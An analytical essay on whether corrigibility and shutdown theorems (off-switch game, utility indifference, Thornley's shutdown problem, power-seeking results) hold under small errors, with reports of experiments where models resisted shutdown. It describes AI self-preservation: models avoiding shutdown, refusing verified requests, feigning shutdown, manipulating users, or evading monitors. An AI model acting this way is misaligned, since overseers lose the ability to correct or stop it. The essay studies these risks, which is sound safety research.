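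Slow change makes the model only somewhat less accurate. If a probability rises by 0.001 with each attempt, it rises by about 0.05 over 50 attempts, and the agent's choice of button roughly reflects the average probability over those attempts. But increasing the length of the goals no longer guarantees a more accurate model, because the probability changes more while the agent pursues them.

Irreversible events are more damaging. Suppose an action has a 30% chance of breaking the robot permanently, and we try to measure this by counting breakdowns in 50 attempts. A broken robot can't try again, so it can complete all 50 attempts only if it never breaks down or breaks down on the last one. Never breaking down is the more likely of the two whenever the chance of a breakdown is below a half. An optimal robot therefore chooses "at most k" for every k, and the method gives an estimate of zero.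 If the robot had even a one-in-a-billion chance of recovering at each step, the theorem would apply in full, because the goals have no deadline. With this way of measuring, even the smallest departure from the assumption that every state is reachable can therefore make the estimate wrong.

Cifuentes's streaks avoid part of the problem by comparing a single breakdown with several safe attempts. An optimal robot is more likely to achieve three safe attempts in a row than one breakdown, but less likely to achieve four, so the chance of a breakdown is between 28% and 32%. But streaks can't distinguish a 60% chance from a 90% chance, because that would require the robot to break down at least twice.

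## Do guarantees that an AI will accept shutdown survive small errors?

An agent with a good model of its world can foresee that people might switch it off, and it can't pursue its goals once it is off. Researchers have therefore looked for designs that are corrigible, meaning they accept correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating the people in charge. Several theorems show that a particular design will accept shutdown under stated assumptions. Since these theorems show that such designs are possible, it would be good news if their guarantees still held when the assumptions were only approximately true.

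### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proved the best-known of these results. In the game, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but isn't sure how much its plan is worth to her. It can carry out the plan at once and bypass the off switch, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch the robot off.

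Suppose the robot thinks the plan has a 90% chance of being worth 10 and a 10% chance of being worth −50. Acting at once is worth 9 − 5 = 4 on average. If the human knows which case she is in and chooses rationally, waiting is worth 9 on average, because she allows the good plan and stops the bad one. The robot learns about what she wants from her decision, and waiting itself loses no value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

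This guarantee assumes that the human chooses well and that the robot's probabilities are correct. The first assumption can fail to some extent. Suppose the human allows a plan worth U with probability 1/(1+e^(−U/β)), so that she often errs when little is at stake and rarely when a lot is. A larger β means more mistakes. If the robot's beliefs about the plan's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting is

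σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π′ is the rate at which the human's probability of allowing a plan rises with the plan's value, and C is the event that she overrides what the robot would otherwise have done. The second term is what the robot would lose if her overrides were random. For this kind of human, the two terms balance at β = σ²/(2|μ|), and the robot waits if β is smaller.

A robot that expects a plan to be worth 10, with a standard deviation of 10, therefore defers to a human with a β of up to 5. A human with a β of 5 would wrongly stop a plan worth 10 about 12% of the time. With a standard deviation of 1, the limit on β falls to 0.05, and a human at that limit almost never misjudges a plan worth as little as 0.5. A robot that is certain of the plan's value defers only to a human who never errs, so the guarantee survives small human errors only if the robot is uncertain.

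The robot that is certain gains very little by bypassing the switch. If its plan is worth 10 and the human would wrongly stop it once in 1,000 times, it gains 0.01 on average. As with the tied options in the first section, a tiny difference in value decides which action the agent takes. Making the robot extremely uncertain isn't a good solution, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot that exaggerates its uncertainty is less valuable to the human.

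The guarantee also requires the human to know enough. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies a version in which the robot and the human may each see things that the other doesn't. Suppose the robot can see that its plan is worth 10, but the human believes, from what she can see, that the plan is harmful and would stop it. The robot then serves her better by disabling the switch, even though she is perfectly rational. A robot that sees everything the human sees never has an incentive to defer to her. Giving the human more information can even make the robot less willing to wait.

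### A reward function with the wrong sign

The assumption that the robot's probabilities are correct is more fragile. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, tests it in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), where a system learns a human's values from her behaviour. The off-switch game is based on this framework. In Carey's example, a system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the human knows which value is correct. She tells the system what to do, and it treats her orders as evidence about her values.

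There is a 10% chance that the system's reward function contains a sign error that makes the harmful outcome look like a gain of 54. The system doesn't know that it might be faulty. A faulty system values the safe action at 1 and the risky one at either 2 or 54, so it takes the risky action whatever the human says. The probability that the system is faulty and the risky action is harmful is 5%, so the expected loss from these cases is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5.

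The remaining cases can't make up for this. When the risky action is good, the human gets 2, which contributes 1 to the average. When it is harmful but the system works, she gets 1 from the safe action, which contributes 0.45. Her expected value is therefore at most −1.05, whatever orders she gives, and she would do better not to run the system. Adding an off switch that the system can ignore makes no difference, because by a faulty system's estimate, shutting down would lose 2 or 54 points, so it attributes the order to human error.

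Carey then hard-codes the shutdown, so the system must stop when the human orders it to. The human can order the safe action first and a shutdown second. A working system follows the first order, for a value of 1. A faulty one starts towards the risky outcome, but the second order stops it before it does any harm, for a value of 0. The expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

The off-switch theorem doesn't cover the faulty system, because the system's beliefs about the human's values are wrong and more evidence can't correct them. Carey objects that people need an off switch most when other precautions have failed. A guarantee that requires a correct reward function and correct starting beliefs doesn't apply in those cases.

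One reply is that the system should have been uncertain about its reward function too. Suppose the faulty system assigned only a 1% probability to the correct function and estimated that the human gave a wrong order one time in 200. An order to shut down would raise its probability that the risky action is harmful from 0.5% to about 50%, and it would obey.

Carey answers that the system would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which is computationally intractable. Developers will therefore use approximations, any of which may contain errors that the system doesn't consider. For example, a system might record a good action and a bad one as the same action. It would predict the human's choices perfectly, and so pass a test of whether it understands her, but perform the bad action every time. If the good action was to shut down, the system would never shut down.

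### Rare errors and small errors

Carey's sign error is unlikely but large, since it turns −50 into 54. If the system's rewards were instead always wrong by less than half a point, it would choose correctly in both cases, because the options differ by 1 in one case and 51 in the other. Even if the options were nearly tied, the loss would be at most twice the error, as with the adviser in the second section.

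The human's expected value is also stable when the sign error is rare. If the error has probability p, her best expected value is 1.5 − 25.5p, so a 1% chance of error lowers it by about a quarter of a point, and the system is worth running if p is below about 5.9%. But the multiplier on p grows as the worst outcome gets worse, and if that outcome is bad enough, the system isn't worth running at any realistic p. If the harmful outcome were −5,000 instead of −50, for example, p would have to be below 0.06%.

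A margin between the best action and the runner-up protects against small errors in the rewards, but no reasonable margin protects against a reversed sign. A hard-coded override can protect against a reversed sign, as long as the system can't avoid the override.

### Paying the system to be indifferent

In Carey's next example, the system can bypass the state where the shutdown button works. A faulty system does so because the human might press the button by mistake, and the expected value is negative again. Giving the system a large reward for shutting down doesn't solve the problem, because working systems would then shut down too and produce nothing.

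Utility indifference, a compromise proposed by Stuart Armstrong, gives a system that shuts down exactly the reward it would have expected from continuing, so the system should neither seek nor avoid the button. In Carey's simple version, this works if the detour reduces the system's reward at all. A faulty system then passes through the state with the button, the human shuts it down, and her expected value is 0.9.

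If the detour gives the system a trivial gain, however, a faulty system takes it and the human's expected value is negative. Carey considers this case equally realistic, since the system might find another use for the button's parts or computing resources. Utility indifference deliberately creates a tie, so a gain of a billionth of a point is enough to make the guarantee fail, and the size of the human's loss does not depend on the size of that gain.

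The designer could tell the system to defer to the human whenever it is indifferent. But a system that is always indifferent between shutting down and its best alternative would then defer whenever it could shut down, so it would have almost no autonomy.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) rewards a system more for accepting updates to its goal, including shutdown, than for refusing them, instead of rewarding both equally. The system can refuse any update without using resources. Its reward for each action is what it predicts it would earn under its original goal if it refused updates, even when it accepts them. Accepting updates adds a bonus δ. Errors of less than δ/2 in these rewards can't make the system refuse. It also has no reason to spend resources on another way of blocking updates, because it can refuse them without using any.

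Hudson acknowledges that the design doesn't discourage the system from blocking updates in other ways if it loses nothing by doing so. The system would still have an incentive to take a detour that brings a small gain, as in Carey's example. Developers would have to make sure that interfering with the update channel always leaves the system worse off.

### A slightly different world

Even an agent with the right goal may behave differently when its environment changes. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (*Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, 2024) study whether an agent that shuts down in one MDP also does so in a similar one. They represent shutdown as a set of safe states that the agent can't leave once it enters.

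They measure similarity with a bisimulation metric, which compares how states behave and ignores what they are called. The distance between two states is the largest value, over all actions, of

c_R × (difference in reward) + c_T × (distance between the distributions of next states),

where c_R and c_T are positive weights that add up to 1. The second distance is the least total effort needed to turn one distribution into the other by moving probability between states, where moving it further costs more. How far apart two next states are depends on this same metric, so the definition takes account of everything that could happen later. To compare two MDPs, Gunter and colleagues match each state with the closest state in the other MDP and take the largest of these distances.

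Suppose that in the first MDP, every policy within ε of optimal reaches a safe state in at most N steps on average. By the theorem, there is some δ such that in any second MDP within distance δ of the first, every policy within ε/2 of optimal reaches a safe state in at most N+1 steps on average. The theorem also requires that in the second MDP, no other state lies within √δ of a safe state.

The permitted change δ may be extremely small. Suppose an agent has the same chance of shutting down at every step. If it takes 10 steps on average to shut down, that chance must fall from 10% to about 9.1% to add one step to the average. If it takes 1,000 steps on average, a fall from 0.1% to about 0.0999% is enough.

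The theorem also assumes that, in the first MDP, every policy that never shuts down is at least ε worse than optimal. This margin excludes agents that are indifferent to shutdown.

Without the condition on nearby states, the result fails for arbitrarily small changes. Gunter and colleagues construct a state in which the agent "plays dead". It earns almost nothing there and has a small probability of escaping at each step. They redirect every route to shutdown into this state. As the escape probability shrinks to zero, so does the distance between the original and modified MDPs, but the agent never shuts down in the modified one. If the escape probability is one in a million, someone who watches the agent for 1,000 steps will almost always think it has shut down. Researchers have observed similar behaviour in digital organisms in evolution experiments.

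Another weakness is that the theorem only concerns whether the agent eventually shuts down. An agent could resist for most of its N steps and still count as safe. With an N of a million, any agent would count as safe if it were given a one-in-a-million chance of shutting down at every step.

### Fixed policies such as language models

The first theorem requires a known reward function and an agent that nearly maximises it, which doesn't describe a language model well. Gunter and colleagues' second theorem takes the policy as fixed and limits how much the probability of eventually reaching a safe state can fall. Each state combines an embedding (the vector that represents a text inside the model) with facts about the world that the model can't observe. The actions are the tokens (pieces of text) that the model can output. A small change in the wording of a question slightly changes its embedding,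 and so changes the state.

The theorem assumes a limit b on how quickly the model's output probabilities change as an embedding moves. If there are |S| states, the size of a perturbation is

½ · |S| · b · (total movement of the states) + (total change in transition probabilities).

For small enough perturbations, the probability of reaching a safe state falls by at most the size of the perturbation multiplied by K(1+K) and by the number of safe states. In the simplest case, where the agent shuts down with the same probability q at each step, K is 1/q. With one safe state, the multiplier is then 110 if q is 10% and 10,100 if q is 1%.

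The guarantee is stable because a small perturbation can create a new route to shutdown but can't suddenly remove one. Redirecting a route from a safe state to another state counts as a large change in transition probabilities, however alike the two states are, so playing dead isn't a counterexample. But the bound quickly becomes vacuous. With 1,000 states, b = 1 and q = 10%, moving each state by a millionth gives a perturbation of 0.5. The formula then allows the probability to fall by 55, although a probability can't fall by more than 1. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that the permitted changes may be too small to be useful.

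Tests on real models show that the wording of instructions can strongly affect whether a model accepts shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which models had to solve a series of maths problems but learned partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Adding an instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4. In follow-up tests at Google DeepMind, three leading models always complied once they were told how to shut themselves down.

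Thorstad takes these results as evidence that clear instructions mostly work, and points out that resisting shutdown in the experiments caused no serious harm. But a sentence or two changed the models' behaviour almost completely, which makes it harder to infer how a model will behave in use from how it behaves in tests. Gunter and colleagues expect this inference to become even harder as models improve, because a more capable model can better tell a test from real use and so represents the two more differently. Developers could at least measure that difference in the embeddings.

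### Safety objectives with margins

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, builds the margins into what the agent wants. The agent plays a version of the off-switch game in which it can also send messages, and it has five objectives in order of priority:

1. Deference: wait for approval instead of acting or switching itself off.
2. Switch access: keep the off switch working.
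3. Truthfulness: send only true messages.
4. Low impact: avoid actions that permanently remove options.
5. The task: do the job, for a value between −B and B.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of its scores on these objectives. The weights must be far enough apart that no gain on the lower objectives can compensate for acting without approval, lying or having an avoidable impact. For example, if B is 1 and the impact penalty is always 0 or 1, the weights can be 8, 5, 4, 3 and 1.

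Suppose the agent acts without approval with probability P. With these weights, waiting instead would raise its total score by at least 3 each time, even if everything else went as badly as possible. So if a policy's expected score is within ε of the best possible, P is at most ε/3. By the same argument, the probability of lying is at most ε/3 and the probability of an avoidable impact is at most ε. Nayebi sets ε to the planning error plus four times the learning error. The planning error is how far the policy falls short of the best one, and the learning error is the largest difference between the learned and true total scores. If both are 0.01, ε is 0.05, and the probability of any violation is at most (1/3 + 1/3 + 1) × 0.05, or about 8%.

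The factor of four is larger than necessary. Nayebi measures the planning error on the true score, so that error already includes any harm from learning the wrong score. If we measure it on the learned score, which is the one a developer can check, the same argument needs only a factor of two.

Larger safety weights increase the margins, but they also magnify errors in the learned safety scores. If each of the five scores is wrong by up to 0.001, the bound with the weights above is 14%. Multiplying the four safety weights by ten reduces the bound to about 6%, and multiplying them further barely reduces it.

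This result is stable only for small errors. Nayebi's abstract describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, which could be small despite rare, large mistakes, but the theorem requires the total score to be nearly right in every possible situation. Carey's sign error, applied to the deference score, would change the total by up to 16 points with these weights and make the bound vacuous. Hard-wiring the objectives, as Nayebi intends, is a reasonable precaution for deference, because software can easily check whether an agent waited, but truthfulness is harder to hard-wire.

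### Several rounds

The guarantee is much weaker if the game lasts several rounds. The agent then maximises a discounted sum of its scores, in which a score t rounds ahead is multiplied by γᵗ. Nayebi's proof requires every margin to exceed 2Mγ/(1−γ), where M is the largest possible score in a round, so that the gain from behaving well now outweighs any effect on later scores.

All the conditions can hold only if γ is below 0.1, while values around 0.99 are common in practice. Nayebi states that suitable weights exist for γ up to about a third, but the low-impact margin is always smaller than the low-impact weight, and M is more than 4.5 times that weight because the three weights above it have to be larger. For larger values of γ, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards, but the proof still fails if γ is a half or more, because a single round can then never gain more than the proof allows for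 later losses.

The bound on violations is proportional to the errors, but each extra round multiplies its largest term by 1/γ. If γ is 0.05, the bound after five rounds is about 168,000 times the errors.

A better proof might reduce this growth, since the agent can satisfy the deference objective in every round by waiting. But the incentives are also a real problem, because an agent that earns points for deference in every round, and none once it is off, has a reason to stay on. With the weights above, a lie loses the agent 8 points once, and each round of deference earns it 8. If a lie would prevent a shutdown and γ is 0.99, two more rounds of deference more than make up for the lost points.

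### Obedience, vigilance and caution

An agent can obey perfectly and still do harm. In one of Nayebi's examples, the plan is worth −2, shutting down is worth −1, and the overseer approves everything. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi adds conditions from Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, who call a system shutdown instructable if it meets three requirements:

- Obedience: the system, including any other agents it has created, shuts down whenever the human requests it.
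- Vigilance: the human requests shutdown whenever, given what she knows, she expects continuing to be worse for her than shutting down.
- Caution: the expected value of shutting down is at least zero, so the system can't make itself indispensable.

Carey and Everitt prove that such a system has non-negative expected value for the human. If continuing would be worse than shutting down, the human requests shutdown and the system obeys. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as shutting down, and shutting down is worth at least zero on average.

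Shutdown alignment, by comparison, requires the system to shut down whenever continuing would be worse for the human, whether or not she asks. A cautious system of this kind is also beneficial on average, and it doesn't need constant supervision. But it can ignore her instructions. In the paper's example, a chatbot manipulates a user into giving the opposite of the instruction she would otherwise have given, and then does the opposite of what she says. It is shutdown aligned because it has correctly worked out what she wants. If her preferences changed and she just wanted it to obey her, the chatbot would be worth −1 to her, while shutting it down would be worth 0.

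Shutdown alignment therefore depends on the system's knowledge of the human's values, which the sign error corrupts. Carey and Everitt prove that a CIRL system, such as the robot in the off-switch game, is shutdown aligned if it knows the human's values exactly, it knows everything she has observed, it controls whether it shuts down, and she never requests an unnecessary shutdown. Their conditions for utility indifference are also demanding. For example, the system must be able to obey a shutdown request whatever it did earlier, and it can't if it has created other agents that won't stop.

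Vigilance also depends on the human's values, but together with obedience it protects her when her preferences change. Carey and Everitt prove that a system with both properties is never worse for her than shutting down, however her preferences and behaviour change, as long as she stays vigilant. They also prove that any system that lacks one or both properties is worse than shutting down after some such change. They conclude that a single lapse in vigilance, or occasional disobedience even in unusual situations, removes the guarantee.

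This conclusion is so strict because the theorem doesn't limit how much harm a lapse can do. Suppose a cautious system meets the other two requirements except in situations with a total probability of p, and continuing in those situations is worse than shutting down by at most L. Its expected value is then at least −pL. If L is fixed, this bound stays close to zero when p is small. Nayebi's single-round guarantee of net benefit has the same form. Over several rounds, Nayebi's formula guarantees a net benefit only if the task goes as well as possible in every round and there are no errors.

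Carey and Everitt also propose an algorithm that maximises performance subject to all three requirements. As they acknowledge, applying it directly requires the human's true utility function, and a developer who had that could simply build a system to maximise it. They suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan's merits to keep the human vigilant, and penalising irreversible effects to keep the system cautious. These might make p small, but they are unlikely to make it zero. If an overseer misses one in 1,000 of the situations that call for a shutdown, the average loss per such situation is at most 0.05 if the loss from each miss is at most 50, but it can reach 1,000 if the loss from a miss can reach a million.

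## Do arguments that AI will resist shutdown survive when agents only roughly fit them?

Other theorems, by contrast, show that agents of a broad kind will interfere with shutdown. For these theorems, as for impossibility results, stability is bad for developers.

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved one of the most general of these results. It concerns an agent with a shutdown button that someone will press with a certain probability. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent the press, which lowers that probability, or try to cause it, which raises it. Its choice affects nothing else. The agent meets six conditions:

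- Option set independence: its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Backward induction: it predicts what would follow each action at the next step, and chooses on that basis.
- Indifference to attempted button manipulation: other things being equal, it doesn't care whether it has tried to influence the button.
- Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries: if it is indifferent between two outcomes, it doesn't care how a lottery divides probability between them.
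- Transitivity: the same axiom as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.
- Better chances: it prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X (with Y as the alternative) to a lower one.

Thornley also assumes that the agent never picks an option when it prefers another available one. The theorem then implies that an agent that prefers staying on will always try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed, and an agent that prefers shutting down will always try to get it pressed.

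Suppose the agent prefers staying on and can lower the chance that the shutdown button is pressed from 50% to 10%. By backward induction, the agent treats leaving the button alone as a gamble with a 50% chance of staying on, and preventing a press as one with a 90% chance. The better chances condition implies that it prefers the second gamble. The two actions also produce different histories, since only one includes an attempt at manipulation, but the two indifference conditions make this difference irrelevant. Transitivity then combines these steps into a preference for preventing a press. The proof doesn't require the agent to maximise expected utility or even to have complete preferences.

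### A small cost of manipulation

The least realistic condition is that the agent is indifferent to manipulating the shutdown button. Manipulating it takes time and resources, and developers can train an agent to dislike doing so.

Suppose an expected utility maximiser gets v more utility from staying on than from shutting down. It can lower the chance that its shutdown button is pressed from 0.5 to 0.1, but doing so carries a penalty of 0.01 utility. Before the penalty, this raises its expected utility by 0.4v, so it interferes only if v is more than 0.025. If v is 1, the penalty would have to be at least 0.4 to deter it. A small penalty therefore deters only agents that hardly care whether they stay on.

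In general, if prevention costs c and lowers the chance of a press from g to f, the agent prevents the press whenever v exceeds c/(g−f). The theorem is therefore stable, because the range of agents that escape it shrinks in proportion to c. But the size of that range also depends on how likely a press is:

| Chance of a press if the agent does nothing | Chance after prevention | A cost of 0.01 deters agents with v up to |
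|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 |

An agent has little reason to interfere with its shutdown button if it thinks it very unlikely that anyone will press it. This no longer holds once the agent learns that someone is about to press the button, which is when people need it not to interfere.

Thornley proves separately that patient agents will give up things they value to prevent a shutdown. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it would rather discover 101 facts at the next step than 50 now. If it places no value on an idle step before a shutdown, it will give up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101. More patient agents will give up more, but an agent with no patience is of little use.

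A trained aversion to preventing shutdown could deter an agent much more than the resources it would have to spend, but Thornley doubts that developers could rely on it, partly because it might be too narrow. An agent that learns not to block people's access to the shutdown button might still mislead them about whether to press it, build a decoy, or create copies of itself that ignore the button. Suppose an agent has ten equally effective ways to prevent a press and a strong aversion to nine of them. It will use the tenth, and is then as likely to stay on as an agent with no aversion.

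The aversion might also be too weak. If it is worth 1 to the agent, and prevention again lowers the chance of a press from 0.5 to 0.1, the aversion is strong enough as long as v is at most 2.5. An agent that never meets a v above 2 in training will pass every test there, then fail when it finds an opportunity worth 3.

### The other conditions

Relaxing the conditions about gambles makes a similar difference. If an agent misjudges the value of each gamble by up to 0.02, its comparison of two actions is wrong by up to 0.04. In the first example, it still prevents the press whenever v exceeds 0.1, if prevention has no downside. The conclusion also weakens gradually if the agent chooses partly at random. The Boltzmann chooser from the section on selection theorems would prevent the press rather than leave the button alone about 98% of the time if v is 1, and about 52% of the time if v is 0.025.

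Giving up backward induction would work, but Thornley points out that an agent that doesn't think even one step ahead is unlikely to be useful. Utility indifference, the compensation scheme from the previous section, violates option set independence, but it has problems with small gains.

An agent that clearly prefers staying on can't easily avoid the theorem's conclusion, but the theorem doesn't apply to an agent with no preference about shutdown.

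### Preferences with large gaps

Another of Thornley's theorems suggests that useful agents will usually have such a preference if their preferences are complete. Suppose the fact-finding agent might discover between 0 and 5 facts, in either a short life or a long one. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer among lives of the same length. If its preferences are also complete and transitive, it can be indifferent between any given short life and at most one long life. So it lacks a preference in at most 6 of the 36 comparisons between a short life and a long one.

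A small departure from completeness doesn't change this much. If the agent has no preference whenever the two lives differ by at most one fact, it lacks a preference in 16 of the 36 comparisons but still has one in the other 20. To lack a preference in all 36, it must find every short life incomparable with every long life, even when one contains 5 facts and the other none. This is why Thornley's proposal, mentioned earlier, needs such wide preferential gaps.

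Thorstad describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents of this kind in small grid worlds, where they collected coins and could press a button that delayed shutdown. The reward encouraged the agents to make every possible game length equally likely, and to collect as many coins as they could in whatever time they had. They learned to do both nearly optimally. But in a game that lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button, such an agent delays shutdown half the time, even though it has no preference for a longer game.

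Thorstad objects that this design sacrifices too much performance. If the short game offers 1 coin and the long game offers 100, the agent averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent gets 100. With two possible lengths, the agent loses at most half of the best total, and only when it can influence how long the game lasts. Many developers might accept this loss, because they want to decide for themselves how long an agent runs.

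*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proposes a different large departure, in which obeying an instruction about shutdown has absolute priority over the task. This makes c infinite, so no value of v is large enough to justify preventing shutdown. The priority has to depend on the instruction, because an agent that always ranked shutdown highest would try to cause its own shutdown. The paper acknowledges that such a rule is hard to learn from data about people's preferences.

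### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Thornley's main theorem doesn't say how many agents will prefer staying on. The power-seeking theorems address this by counting goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, consider agents that act optimally in an MDP, and define the power of a state as

(1−γ)/γ × the average, over many reward functions, of (best achievable value from the state − the state's own reward).

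Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a shutdown state it can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can instead choose between two states and stay in either, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

Turner and colleagues then take a reward function and shuffle its rewards among the states. Suppose one action leads to a region that contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do after another action, and the agent can reach each region only through its own action. Then at least as many shuffles make the first action optimal as the second. Shutdown leaves the agent only one thing to do, so avoiding it is optimal for "most" reward functions in this sense.

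*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that an agent need not be optimal to tend to seek power. In its example, the video-game character Pac-Man can die, reach a cherry or reach an apple, and there are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. An optimal agent survives in four of the six, as does an agent that always picks the worst outcome. An agent that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 always survives in two of the six and survives half the time in the other four.

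In all three cases, the average chance of death is one third, the same as if the agent ignored utilities and picked an outcome at random. This is because the shuffling treats the three outcomes alike. The theorem still holds without optimality because the counting doesn't depend on the agent choosing well.

Retargetability replaces optimality as the assumption. An agent's decision procedure is retargetable if, for every goal that leads it to choose death, n shuffled versions of that goal lead it to survive, and no two of these goals share a version. At least n times as many goals then lead to survival as to death. A procedure that always makes the same choice is not retargetable. A learning algorithm too weak to find its way out of the first room of the game Montezuma's Revenge is not retargetable either, because no reward elsewhere can make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli therefore expect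 better training methods to fit the assumption more closely.

They also conjecture that if a procedure converges to one that tends to seek power, it will show the same tendency after a finite time, under mild conditions. For any single set of shuffled goals, this is true if the limiting procedure has no ties, because a small enough error can't reverse any of finitely many strict inequalities. It can fail if there are ties, because a procedure could favour death by a margin of 1/t after t steps, whatever the goal, and still converge to one that favours neither outcome.

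### Agents that learn their goals

Even a retargetable training method might not produce an agent that pursues its training reward. Turner has argued that trained agents generally don't optimise for reward itself, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) applies this caution to the power-seeking theorems.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to close this gap. They assume that training gives the agent some goal for which its behaviour in training was optimal, and that every such goal is equally likely. The agent then enters a new situation, where it can either shut down or continue to states it never visited in training. It can't return to any state it did visit. They also assume that all rewards are at least zero.

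Suppose a goal makes shutdown optimal in a new situation. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep revisiting produces a goal that favours staying on, because the agent can collect the larger reward repeatedly. The new goal is still compatible with training, because neither state appeared in training. Later rewards must count for enough, so if the agent first reaches the state after ten steps and returns every ten steps, the discount factor γ must be above about 0.93. With n such states, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that don't, so the agent avoids shutdown with a probability of at least n/(n+1), or 90% for nine states.

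Krakovna and Kramar drop the assumption that the agent optimises its training reward, but they assume that all goals compatible with its training are equally likely. If training instead makes each goal that accepts shutdown w times as likely as each goal that avoids it, the guaranteed probability of avoiding shutdown becomes n/(n+w). With nine states (n = 9), this probability is 89% if w is 1.1, 50% if w is 9 and only 1% if w is 891. A slightly uneven distribution of goals therefore hardly matters. But there is no reason to think that w is close to 1, particularly if developers have trained the agent to accept shutdown in similar situations.

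### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad illustrates this last point with snakes. Someone who has learned not to steal other people's garden snakes won't steal an unattended albino snake, even if they have never seen one. Modern AI models also apply what they have learned to new cases. A model that has learned to respect shutdown requests will probably respect an unfamiliar one, and adding more ways to disobey doesn't make obedience much less likely.

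In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad also challenges the method of counting goals. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem of Turner and colleagues implies that most reward functions favour going there. So either developers have an easy way to make agents harmless, or a sensible agent will value all these states alike and the number of states is little help in predicting what it will do. The result depends on how the modeller describes the situation, as it did with the choice of units in the first section.

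These objections are convincing against the claim that a typical trained agent will avoid shutdown. They don't affect Thornley's main theorem, which doesn't count goals. Thorstad replies that the theorem leaves out the shutdown request. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, a request gives an agent evidence that continuing would be harmful, and an agent that cares about people's wishes will not be indifferent between obeying and resisting.

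Thornley's doubts about trained aversions apply here too, because learned respect for people's wishes could also be too narrow or too weak. An agent that still wants to stay on would have more reason to interfere after a shutdown request, because it would then know that someone is close to certain to press the button. The request is helpful evidence only if the agent's values are roughly right, as the failures of the off-switch game showed.

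Thorstad answers that an agent can be imperfectly aligned without being so indifferent to people that it would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. He mainly criticises arguments for existential risk, which depend on agents resisting shutdown even when continuing would be catastrophic. He also notes that an agent could avoid shutdown without seizing enough resources to disempower humanity. But a developer who just wants an off switch to work has reason to worry about much less extreme agents.

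### What do current models do?

The three models that usually avoided shutdown in Schlatter and colleagues' experiments, described in the previous section, were the most capable of the thirteen tested. Grok 4, the most resistant, still avoided shutdown 67% of the time when instructed to comply even if the task was unfinished, but only 2% of the time when that instruction took priority over every other. In the follow-up at Google DeepMind, explaining the reason for the shutdown also eliminated resistance. However, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* notes that, for most models, the instruction worked less well in the system prompt, where developers usually put their most authoritative instructions, than in the user's message.

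The results don't show whether these models had a strong preference for staying on. An instruction could work because a model's preference for continuing is weak (a small v) or because its preference for following instructions is strong (a large c). Thorstad also warns against drawing broad conclusions from a single study of one task.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence. The team, which includes Thornley, inserted shutdown requests into recordings of AI agents at work and asked seven models to continue from there. The models could check whether a request came from the operator. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply with 0.8% of requests in one set of programming tasks, 3.6% in a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers.

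The rates were often much higher when the models had no way to check a request. The team also hid false shutdown requests in files that the models had to read, where the right response was to keep working. The results for four of the models on the command-line tasks show how difficult it is to avoid both kinds of error:

| Model | Failed to comply, check available | Failed to comply, no check | Stopped for a false request, no check |
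|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |

The low rates with a check support Thorstad's view that much apparent resistance comes from unclear requests. But some models refused even after confirming that a request was genuine, and these refusals accounted for 61% of the failures in the developer sessions. Kimi K3, for example, confirmed one request and then asked for a delay because its finished work was "unsubmitted".

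Biyani and colleagues didn't test whether a model would disable an off switch, so their results bear only indirectly on Thornley's theorem. In most failures on the two sets of benchmark tasks, the model kept working without refusing or asking for a delay. A monitor that looked only for explicit refusals would have missed these failures.

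## Does a nearly correct model of human preferences lead to nearly correct behaviour?

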